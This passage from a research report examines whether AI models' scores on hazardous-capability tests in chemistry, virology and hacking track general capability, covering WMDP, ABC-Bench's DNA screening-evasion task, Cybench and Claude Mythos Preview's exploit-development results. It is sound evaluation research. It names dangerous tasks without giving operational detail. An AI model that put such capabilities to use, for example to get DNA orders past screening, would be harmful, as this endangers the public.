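Krakauer also finds that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the first component is removed, and takes this as a sign that models trade some skills against others. Much of this pattern would appear even without a trade-off. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, the parts left over must add up to about zero for each model, so their correlations average about −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school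 arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two smaller groups of skills beneath the general factor.

A much broader set of tests shows little sign of such groups. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test capabilities and 39 test safety-related behaviour, such as bias and refusing harmful requests. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly different abilities, two reasoning tests would rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would, but often they did not. Of the four types of capability test, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

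Desai and colleagues found the same thing in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted which were correct, once using a single ability for each model and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a question the model answered correctly gets a higher predicted chance of success than one it answered wrongly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

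The method can detect separate abilities where they exist. Models that score well on tests of refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on over-refusal tests, because they also refuse more harmless requests. For these pairs of tests, modeling separate abilities instead of one improved the AUC by 0.062.

However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing types of test. A large shared component can make two abilities look identical, so reasoning and knowledge may still differ in smaller ways. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests that use a language model to grade free-form answers formed a separate group. A general factor computed mainly from multiple-choice exams may therefore partly reflect skill at that format, and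 could predict performance on hazardous tasks with open-ended answers less well.

Researchers could tell the two worlds apart more directly by giving models an unusual test that their developers could not have prepared them for. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on such a test still follow the general factor, but notes that outsiders don't know what models saw in training. Some existing results come close to such a test. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and they write software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that skills transfer. It is less clear how far they transfer to tasks more remote from the training data, including those whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI still treats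 the reason for the correlations as an open question.

### Ability profiles and models with several axes

A more basic limitation of factor analysis is that it can only find abilities on which the models in the sample differ. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, point out that a capability that nearly all models share, or nearly all lack, explains none of the variation between them, so no factor will represent it. This is a serious problem for dangerous capabilities. If no current model can carry out a crucial step in making a weapon, every model scores zero on that step, and the general factor contains no information about which model will be the first to manage it.

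Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead define the abilities in advance, from logical reasoning to knowledge of the natural sciences. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they wrote 18 scales for how much of each ability a question demands. Each scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Plotting a model's success rate against the level of demand gives its ability on each scale, a measure that does not depend on which other models took the test.

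Comparing a model's profile with the demands of a new question can help predict whether the model will answer it correctly. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For 15 models, predictions based on the scales had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task that the predictor had not seen. They were more accurate than predictions made directly from the text of the questions. That comparison doesn't show how much 18 scales improve on one, and the researchers chose the number 18 rather than deriving it from the models' results.

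The ADeLe Team also argue that models are too uneven to have just one to three underlying capabilities. This doesn't follow, because factors describe the differences between models rather than the strengths and weaknesses of each one. If every model is good at recalling facts and bad at visual puzzles, each is uneven, but a single number may still capture most of the differences between them.

A single ability scale cannot fit both humans and AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the summer of 2026 therefore includes human test-takers and rates each human and model on four ability axes instead of one: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark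 has its own weights for the four abilities, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum minus the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fall on the same axis as ordinary graduate-level science, so hazardous knowledge does not form a separate axis.

The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis, although some of the improvement probably comes from fitting the human scores. The axes are also uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and repeated runs produced different axes without extra assumptions. The runs agreed only under the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Nobody has given the leading models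 the tests that best define the fourth axis.

### Few models, related families and saturated tests

Small samples weaken much of this evidence. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.70 across seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.95. Krakauer's main evidence that the general factor has weakened is a comparison of two groups of seven models. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. The first period is also about twice as long, which by itself would tend to raise the correlations between benchmarks in the first group.

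Many leaderboard models are close relatives, because anyone can train an open model a little further and submit it as a new entry. A hundred variants of ten original models may provide little more information than the ten originals. Ilić and Gignac therefore reduced 3,862 leaderboard models to 591, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete scores. Desai and colleagues repeatedly drew whole families of models at random and recalculated the correlations each time. The spread of the results shows how much the correlations depend on particular families.

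Saturated tests cause the opposite error. Once most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, so the test correlates less with other tests. This can look like a new dimension of ability when the test no longer distinguishes well between models. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model barely outscored the median one. Krakauer's analysis includes MMLU, on which the leading models' scores are levelling off at around 94%, so saturation may also explain part of the apparent decline of the general factor.

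### Prediction without a single cause

A factor can be a good predictor without being a cause. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate this with thermometers and economic indexes. Several poor thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises many companies' results without causing them, but it can still be useful for forecasting. Similarly, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that the general factor in human intelligence predicts school achievement, job performance, income and even longevity, although it is still disputed whether the factor causes test performance or results from it.

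Neither of Burnham's worlds, in its pure form, fits all the evidence on AI models. Their skills carry over to an undisclosed game, so they are not completely independent, but some models excel at agentic coding and are unexceptional at advanced mathematics, so a single ability can't explain everything. The correlations can't show where the truth lies between these extremes, but forecasting hazardous-task scores doesn't require knowing this, provided that new models resemble those used to fit the forecast.

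The cause of the correlation matters when developers change how they train. If one ability produces all the scores, the link between general capability and a hazardous skill should hold after such a change. If the scores rise together because developers work on everything at once, the link could break in the first model whose developer trains it intensively in virology or excludes virology from its training. A high correlation among past models would not help predict this.

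## How closely do hazardous-task scores follow general capability?

Across models ranging from weak to strong, scores on tests of hazardous knowledge follow general capability about as closely as scores on ordinary exams do. The evidence is thinner for tasks that require a model to act. Among the leading models, refusals also distort the scores, sometimes by more than the differences in skill the tests are meant to detect.

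### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues made an early direct measurement in *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and report the higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions. They used each model's value on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. The published scores run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

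One of these benchmarks was WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It wasn't among the 12 ordinary benchmarks used to calculate the capability score, so WMDP results don't contribute to the score that predicts them.

| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with capability score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.875 | 0.911 |
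| Chemical security | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper prints these figures as negative because it counts a low WMDP score as safe. Squaring the figures in the first column shows that general capability accounts for 77%, 66% and 74% of the variance in ranks. With 26 models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.74 to 0.94 for biosecurity and 0.62 to 0.91 for chemistry, so the differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

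For comparison, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.777 for GPQA, a graduate-level science test. WMDP scores therefore followed general capability at least as closely as scores on an ordinary science exam did. This is probably partly because of overlapping content, since MMLU includes questions on virology, college chemistry and computer security.

The second column covers the 21 models with known or estimated training compute. Hazardous knowledge followed compute about as closely as it followed the capability score. We would expect this if larger models trained on more text store more information of every kind, so the correlations don't show that a single ability causes them. The sample also mixes very weak models with much stronger ones, which raises correlations, and all the models are now old. A similar capability score would still be possible today. *One Capability or Many?*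 (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, found that one component explained 79.4% of the variance among recent frontier models. Nobody appears to have repeated the WMDP comparison on such recent models.

WMDP measures only part of what a hazardous task requires. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chemistry questions cover synthesis, procurement, purification, analysis and deployment, among other topics. Domain experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. In the standard procedure, testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four options and count the most likely one as its choice. Because the model doesn't write an answer, it has little opportunity to refuse, which helps to explain why WMDP scores follow capability so closely.

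The test doesn't measure whether a model can plan a project, notice that an experiment has failed or work out why. The Beam report cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says WMDP tests generally hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can inflate apparent capability. Contamination could also inflate the correlation, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data.

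For chemistry, this is most of the direct evidence. Biology and cyber offence also have tests of practical tasks.

### Forecasting agentic tasks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) examined whether a general measure can forecast how well models act as agents on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (research engineering tasks in machine learning).

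They considered two general measures. One was the first principal component of ordinary benchmarks, as in Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these votes. The forecast has two steps:

general capability = c × release date + d

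benchmark score = σ(e × general capability + f)

The first step uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The second step uses all models. As before, σ is the same logistic curve. Pimpale and colleagues also tried replacing the release date with training compute, and predicting the benchmark score directly without a general capability measure.

The researchers had too few agentic scores to test the method on, so they tested it on 38 open models and six ordinary benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date and predicted the scores of each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups. When predicting scores on a benchmark, they left that benchmark out of the principal component.

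Predictions of a new model's scores from its first component had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 from Elo, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. For frontier models, forecasts that used the release date to estimate the first component, and then used that estimate to predict scores, were off by 8.2 points. The error was 9.5 points when Elo was the intermediate step and 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from the date. A general measure was much more informative than the date alone, but an error of seven or eight points is large for a model near a safety threshold. These errors come from question-and-answer tests and from forecasts over short periods, sometimes only two months.

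For the agentic forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo, because nearly every frontier model has a rating. Their data include 13 models with both an Elo rating and a Cybench score, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.86. But these models range from GPT-3.5 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the nine released between June and October 2024, the correlation is 0.70:

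| Model | Elo | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 1284 | 33.1% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 1268 | 26.9% | 15% |
| o1-mini | 1306 | 18.2% | 15% |
| GPT-4o (August) | 1285 | 20.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1258 | 12.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1268 | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1248 | 11.6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 7.8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1176 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

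The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have the same Elo rating, but Claude solved twice as many of the hacking exercises. GPT-4o mini has a higher rating than either but solved fewer exercises.

The SWE-bench column suggests that skill at agentic programming explains these gaps better than a special talent for hacking does. Among the same nine models, the rank correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench is 0.95. Most of the models that hack better than their Elo ratings predict are also better at fixing ordinary bugs. Elo partly measures how much people like a model's answers, and a test of agentic programming seems to capture skills that Elo misses. A residual on a hazardous task can therefore be large because the general measure is poor, and adding a harmless test of related skills can shrink it.

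Nine models are too few to establish how closely hazardous-task scores follow general capability. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, and the interval for the correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.77 to 0.99. Each Cybench exercise is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the difference between Claude and Llama is only three exercises.

Elicitation can matter more than any of these differences. Pimpale and colleagues gave every model the same simple set of tools, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%. General capability was identical in the two cases, yet the scores differ by 29 points, several times the typical error in the backtests. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, one for simple tools and one for the best public systems:

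| Benchmark | Simple tools | Best public systems |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, later models came close to the higher forecast. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On hacking, progress may have been faster than the forecast, which was for a 90% score on Cybench around December 2026 (95% interval April 2026 to April 2029). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Claude Mythos because, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids and hospitals. Doing that is harder than most practice exercises, although this evidence isn't a Cybench score.

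A forecast based on release date can be wrong either because general capability grows faster than expected or because the hazardous skill diverges from general capability. Only the second would be evidence against the general factor. Pimpale and colleagues warned in advance that general capability might grow faster than they forecast, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length.

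### Current tests in biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tests many leading AI models on biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology labs, such as why an attempt to isolate a virus has failed. The test targets tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. It leaves out general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI considers it substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP.

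Scores on the VCT have risen along with scores on ordinary tests. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluated 27 models on eight biology tests, including the biology parts of GPQA, MMLU and WMDP. The best score on the text-only version of the VCT more than quadrupled over about three years, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, higher than any human expert who had taken it.

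Scores that rise together over three years are weak evidence that general capability explains differences between models of the same age. The nine highest scores in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* belong to models released between December 2024 and November 2025. They range from 28% for GPT-4.5 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, and their rank correlation with release date is 0.79. But o3 and o4-mini came out on the same day and scored 44% and 37%, and GPT-4.5 scored seven points lower than o1 despite coming out almost three months later. Of the latter two, only o1 reasons at length before it answers, which again suggests that some apparent differences specific to a hazardous test reflect broader differences between models.

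A better comparison would be between biology scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). SecureBio has built most of what this requires. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines several biosecurity tests into one number, using what SecureBio says is the same method as the ECI. The public dashboard covers nine developers and more than three years. But SecureBio doesn't appear to have reported how closely the two indexes agree, overall or among models released close together.

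SecureBio has instead published a chart of biological against cyber capability, without a correlation coefficient, and concludes from it that biology will follow the same path as hacking. A rising pattern would support this conclusion only weakly, because it could appear simply because newer models score higher on both. Like the ECI, the Bio Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension, so it can't show whether knowledge of virology and skill at designing DNA go together.

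SecureBio's agentic tests give some reason to doubt that hazardous-task scores always follow general capability. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology and programming. Fragment Design requires short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. Screening Evasion tests whether a model can get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Liquid Handling Robot requires a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. The scores below are averages over ten runs and exclude refused attempts.

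| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% (refused 52%) | no score (refused 90%) | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (refused 50%) | refused all | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused 58%) | refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (refused 28%) | refused all | 73% (refused 10%) |
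| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Scores on Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot have a rank correlation of −0.35 across the eight models, whereas a strong common factor would make them positively correlated. The correlation is −0.21 without the three models that refused at least half of Fragment Design. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the oldest models in the group, ranked second on Fragment Design and last on Liquid Handling Robot.

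This is weak evidence against a common factor. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.85 to 0.47. The robot scores are noisy, with standard errors of up to 14 points, and two models already score 100%. Scores also depend on how carefully a model checks its work. When Liu and colleagues had o4-mini write programs for a real robot and showed it the error messages, all three assemblies worked, which was better than its result in simulation. They suggest that the model had not always tested its work in the simulator. A low score may therefore reflect how a model uses its tools more than what it knows about biology.

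The human scores are also a low baseline. The experts had to solve the tasks by programming, although many biologists would normally use dedicated design software, and some experts lost marks for coding errors.

Easy questions cause a related problem. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. When most of a test is too easy, a correlation based on total scores gives those difficult tasks little weight, so the general factor could predict the total well but the difficult tasks poorly.

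### Refusals

Many leading models decline to answer questions about dangerous biology. Refusals lower a model's hazardous-task score but not its capability, and they seldom affect the ordinary benchmarks used to estimate the general factor. The model therefore scores lower on hazardous tasks than the factor predicts, which looks like a lack of skill.

Testers can count refusals as failures or leave them out. Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 66% of the remaining questions right. Its score is 43% if refusals count as failures and 66% if they are left out. If it had attempted every question, it could have scored anywhere from 43% to 78%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have gotten right. If it refuses 90% and gets 70% of the rest right, the range is 7% to 97%, and the test provides almost no information about its capability.

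SecureBio encountered both situations when it tested GPT-5.5. On a test of practical work with especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. On a similar test of general molecular biology, Opus 4 refused over half the questions and again scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest.

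Claude Opus 4 came out almost a year before these tests, so its lead is surprising. It may be very good at practical biology, or it may have refused the harder questions and been scored only on the easier ones. Leaving out refusals is fair only if the refused questions are as difficult as the others, and there is no reason to expect that, since the most hazardous questions often require the most specialised knowledge.

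Answers are also hard to sort into refusals and attempts. In SecureBio's tests of protein design, GPT-5.5 often declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task required. On one task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks. Counting such answers as failures understates how much help the model gave, and excluding them discards evidence of what it can do.

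Refusals matter more because their rates differ between developers and have risen in some model families. In ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 refused all of the Screening Evasion task. If refusals count as zero, the older model scores 39% on that task and the newer one 0%. If the same pattern held across a whole sample, hazardous skill could appear to fall as general capability rises. SecureBio notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family on its Bio Capabilities Index because of refusals.

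Leaving out the models that refuse doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation then covers only developers whose models answer the questions. IQuest Lab's *UBio ARCK*, a biology leaderboard, omits all Claude models because they refused a substantial share of its questions.

There is also direct evidence that models' willingness to refuse varies separately from other traits. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found three broad dimensions, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. As in Desai and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A hazardous-task score that counts refusals as failures therefore reflects both a model's strictness and its skill.

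The cleanest remedy is to test a version of the model without safety training or filters. For a later OpenAI model, SecureBio tested such a "railfree" version alongside the one intended for release (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). The gap between the two versions' scores measures the effect of the safeguards, and the railfree score is the one to compare with general capability. Outside testers can do this only when a developer gives them access to the railfree version.

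### How the choice of metric changes the correlation

Even when every model answers, the correlation with general capability depends on what the score rewards. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four benchmarks for AI agent safety. These benchmarks measure safe behaviour rather than dangerous skill, but the statistical problem is the same. The paper tests up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and uses MMLU and GPQA to measure general knowledge.

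In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each agent behaved unsafely. About 53% of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. Specificity is the share of safe records that the model calls safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. F1, the benchmark's official metric, combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of the model's warnings that are correct.

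| Metric | Rank correlation with MMLU | Rank correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

All three rows use the same answers from the same 20 models. A researcher would conclude that the benchmark largely follows general capability if they reported F1, but that it hardly does if they reported specificity. The contrast persisted when Wang and colleagues left out each developer in turn.

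A high correlation doesn't make F1 the better metric. A program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, because it catches all the unsafe records and 53% of its warnings are correct. Five models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm, another of the four, has agents attempt harmful tasks and rates a model as safer the less of each task it completes. A model that tries and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B has the safest score and one of the lowest GPQA scores. In dangerous-capability evaluations, by contrast, a model that refuses can look as incapable as one that fails.

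The audit also shows that correlations from small samples are unreliable. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models and fell to 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The comparisons of eight or nine models in ABC-Bench, Cybench and the VCT are open to the same kind of error.

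### Incremental validity remains untested

No published study appears to have directly tested whether hazardous-task scores improve predictions of an outside outcome once general capability is known. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they used safety scores instead of hazardous-task scores. They removed the part of each safety score and each outcome that general knowledge predicts, and correlated what was left.

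General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, and no safety score added detectably to that prediction. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, was only 0.08, while AgentHarm's was 0.72 after the adjustment. Some of this agreement is expected, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. It still shows that two tests of the same behaviour can agree on something that general knowledge doesn't predict, which is the pattern that real skill in a hazardous domain should produce.

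The finding that safety scores added nothing to predictions of task success is much weaker. With about 20 models, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an adjusted correlation only if it was 0.62 or larger. In the earlier example, where hazardous-task scores raised the explained variation in uplift from 36% to 43%, the adjusted correlation would be about 0.32. Detecting a correlation that small with the same reliability would take roughly 75 models, each with a general capability score, a hazardous-task score free of refusals and a measured effect on what people can do.

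## When do hazardous skills depart from general capability?

Even when hazardous-task scores follow general capability across a group of models, a single model can depart from the pattern. The most discussed case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 did far better at hacking than expected from the trend among earlier models. Developers have also deliberately created departures by removing a hazardous skill from a model or training one in.

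### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI publishes versions of its Capabilities Index for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. To compute them, it keeps the general index's logistic formula and its difficulty and slope for each benchmark, but re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.10. A model that scores 73% on it has an implied mathematics index of 160, because σ(0.10 × (160 − 150)) ≈ 73%. If the model's general index is 155, it does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general index of 160.

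The cyber index needs an extra step because the general index includes almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI first refits the whole index with 34 cyber benchmarks added, then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The 34 benchmarks come from 15 test suites, only one of which focuses on defence. Nearly half of the benchmarks appear to be OpenAI's simulated computer networks, each counted separately.

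Epoch AI then rescales every index to match the general one at Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). Each domain's index therefore rises exactly 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, however much models improved in that domain. Even if hacking skill had grown twice as fast as mathematical skill, both indices would have risen by the same amount. So the cyber index can reveal a sudden jump, or one developer's models pulling ahead, but not whether cyber skill has outpaced general capability in the long run.

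### Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

The lead is mainly in developing exploits. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models known weaknesses in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, only two months older, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety testing, describes 250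 attempts, so the success rate was 72%.

A jump from under 1% to 72% could come from a new skill or from steady improvement, because an exploit works only if every step does. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn a weakness into a complete attack. The Firefox result also depends largely on two bugs, which nearly every successful run used. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. In total it exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

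The evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with the model, which meant much more searching. In curl, a code library that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. A model can evidently be far ahead in one hacking skill and only slightly ahead in another.

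Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers had used an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, and because several of the tests were nearly saturated. On the 35 Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten tries at each, so a better model could not have scored higher.

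A test can also saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 real weaknesses, but its developers estimate that only 60–70% permit the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. ExploitGym and other new, harder tests eventually revealed the gap between the two models.

### Whether general capability jumped too

If general capability rose just as much, the gain in hacking was not a departure from it. Anthropic's account suggests that this is what happened. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Carlini and colleagues did not test this explanation with an experiment, and training on code covers much of what hacking requires.

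Anthropic also calculates its own version of the general index, mostly from internal benchmarks. To look for acceleration, it splits the trend among its leading models at one model and compares the growth before and after. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the results:

| Where the trend splits | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
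| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

General capability therefore grew faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, wherever the split is. The size of the change is very uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

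Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, has a figure that is easier to compare with the cyber result. In it, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above a line through Anthropic's earlier leading models, and that line rises 13.6 points a year. So Mythos Preview was about 5 months ahead of Anthropic's general trend, compared with 7 months on the cyber trend. Opus 4.7 is only 1.0 point above the line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the difference between the two models to Mythos Preview's larger size.

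These figures suggest that most of the jump in cyber performance reflected a jump in general capability, but they have different baselines. Epoch AI's cyber trend draws on several developers' models. Anthropic's general trend covers only its own models, which had fallen behind the leaders on general benchmarks. On Epoch AI's general index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when the trend for leading models was at 157.1, so it was nearly 2 months behind.

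A fairer comparison requires a public general index for Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI does not list one. On Anthropic's scale, Mythos Preview is about 4.5 points above Opus 4.7, whose public index is 155.9. If points on the two scales are about the same size, Mythos Preview's public index would be roughly 160.4.

Mythos Preview's successor provides a check. Anthropic released it in June 2026 as Claude Mythos 5 and as Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Because they are the same model, their general indexes should be close. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, so it was at least about 5 months ahead of the cyber trend.

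| Model | General index | General trend at release | Position on general trend | Position on cyber trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 160.1 | 1 month behind | 3 months ahead |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 160.4 (converted) | 159.5 | 1 month ahead | 7 months ahead |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 (from Fable 5) | 162.0 | half a month ahead | at least 5 months ahead (inferred) |

All three models are roughly four to six months further ahead in cyber than in general capability. Mythos Preview was therefore a general leap by Anthropic's standards, but unusually good at hacking by the standards of the whole field. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the 90% interval for Fable 5's general index extends nearly 3 months on either side, and Mythos Preview's cyber lead could be as small as 3 months. Including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the general trend also pulls the line towards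 them, but refitting it without them increases Fable 5's lead over it only to about 1 month.

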